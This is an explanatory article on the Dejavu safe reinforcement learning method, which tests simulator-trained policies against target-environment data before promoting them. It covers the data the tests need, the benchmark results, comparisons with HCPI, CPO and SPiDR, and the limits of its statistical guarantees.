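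### How much data a test needs

The amount of data depends mainly on the slack s, the difference between the limit and the candidate's expected cost. For a test with error level α, the expected number of runs is at least

2 ln(1/α) × (w − d) / s

when the allowance for costs after the recording is negligible. In the first benchmark, w is about 272, d is 5 and the first test has a level of 0.01875, so the minimum is about 2,120/s. Even a candidate with no cost at all needs 424 runs on average. One with an expected cost of 4 needs at least 2,120, about twice the 1,024 that the experiments allow for a test. A cap of 117 instead of 2.72 would raise these numbers more than fortyfold, which is why Tangri and Calliess accept such a low cap.

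A policy that uses its whole budget could pass only by chance, so Dejavu favours policies with a clear safety margin, at some loss of reward. To avoid wasting data on the others, it rejects a candidate early if the sceptic's wealth is growing too slowly to reach its target within the test's data limit. A mistaken rejection loses a good candidate but doesn't affect safety.

Simulator errors matter because they change the slack, which is the gap between the cost limit and the policy's cost. If the limit is 5 and a candidate policy has a cost of 3 in the simulator, the slack appears to be 2. If the real cost is 4, the slack is only 1, and the minimum above doubles. If the real cost is 6, the policy should not pass, however much data is collected. Tangri and Calliess bound the loss of slack, but the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, an average error of 0.001 in the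 transition probabilities allows a loss of up to 9.9 under the bound, which is more than the cost limit in each benchmark.

The claim that safety doesn't depend on the simulator concerns only the probability of a wrong promotion. With a poor simulator, Dejavu may reject every candidate policy and keep the incumbent indefinitely.

### Tests with deliberately wrong simulators

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with other methods on three tasks, with 20 training runs each. Two of the tasks, HalfCheetahVelocity and PointGoal, are versions of tasks in CRAX. HalfCheetahVelocity assigns a cost when a running robot exceeds 3.21 m/s, and PointGoal assigns one for entering hazards or touching walls. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid and incurs a cost for each visit to an icy tile. The target environments were also simulated, but with different settings that made the training simulators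 too optimistic.

| Task | Cost limit | Difference between target and simulator | Target steps used by Dejavu | Target steps used by HCPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 5 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, mass and damping equal or lower | 9.57 million | 9.86 million |
| PointGoal | 8 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, damping 10–35% lower, actions delayed by a step | 8.65 million | 9.86 million |
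| IcyLake | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million | 0.98 million |

The total allowance was 0.075, plus 0.025 for the initial policy, so at most 10% of runs should ever have deployed an unsafe policy. Tangri and Calliess report that Dejavu met this requirement in every task, and they plot the share of unsafe runs without giving numbers. Twenty runs are a weak check on such a rate, because a method that failed in 20% of runs would still have a 21% chance of producing no more than two failures.

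Dejavu earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI was safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. CPO, which learned directly in the target, earned the most but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. SPiDR was safe in all three tasks and earned less than Dejavu.

The comparison with HCPI doesn't isolate the effect of the new test. Dejavu trained each candidate for 4.1 million simulated steps, while HCPI made a single CPO update from 64 recorded runs. Some of Dejavu's advantage may therefore come from having a simulator. Giving HCPI the same simulator-trained candidates would show how much the test contributes.

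SPiDR used no target data in the main comparison, but Tangri and Calliess had first tuned its penalty weight for each task by trying several weights in the target and counting how many runs deployed an unsafe policy. On a physical robot, those runs would mean real violations. Dejavu needed no such tuning, and its default settings came from a different benchmark, but it used millions of steps in the target. At 60 actions per second, the rate of the race car in the SOOPER tests, 9.57 million steps would take about 44 hours of driving.

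The published promotion rule doesn't fit IcyLake. IcyLake's recordings end after 100 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the allowance for later costs would be 36.6, and no candidate could meet the limit of 1.4. The experiment presumably counted no cost after an episode ended, which is reasonable because IcyLake episodes last only 100 steps. In the other two tasks, which have 1,000 steps, the allowance is only 0.004.

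### Does a training guarantee cover the trained policy?

The theorem of As and colleagues covers each individual policy trained with SPiDR if the penalty is large enough. Tangri and Calliess are therefore partly unfair to SPiDR when they argue that its guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the individual policy in the environment where it will run. But the simulators alone aren't enough to check whether the penalty is large enough. Dejavu's test uses data from the target environment, so it can detect an error that all the simulators share.

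However, the test's guarantee is also about a procedure. An error level of 0.0125 means that the test passes a given unsafe candidate with a probability of at most 1.25%, not that a policy that has passed is 98.75% likely to be safe. Thomas and colleagues similarly write that calling a policy safe is a statement about our belief, given the data, and not about the policy itself.

Suppose 1,000 laboratories each test one candidate at this level. If their simulators are so poor that 990 candidates are unsafe, up to 12 unsafe policies may pass, along with at most 10 safe ones. More than half of the deployed policies could then be unsafe, even though every test met its error level. If only 500 candidates are unsafe, about six may pass, along with up to 500 safe ones. These are worst cases, because a candidate far above the limit is much less likely to pass than one just above it.

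Simulator quality therefore affects how confident we can be in a policy that passes the test, even though it doesn't change the test's error rate. A cautious training method raises the share of safe candidates, and Tangri and Calliess suggest using SPiDR to produce them. They also suggest *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, which calculates lower bounds on a robot's performance and safety before deployment. Dejavu could then check each policy against data from the specific environment where it will run.
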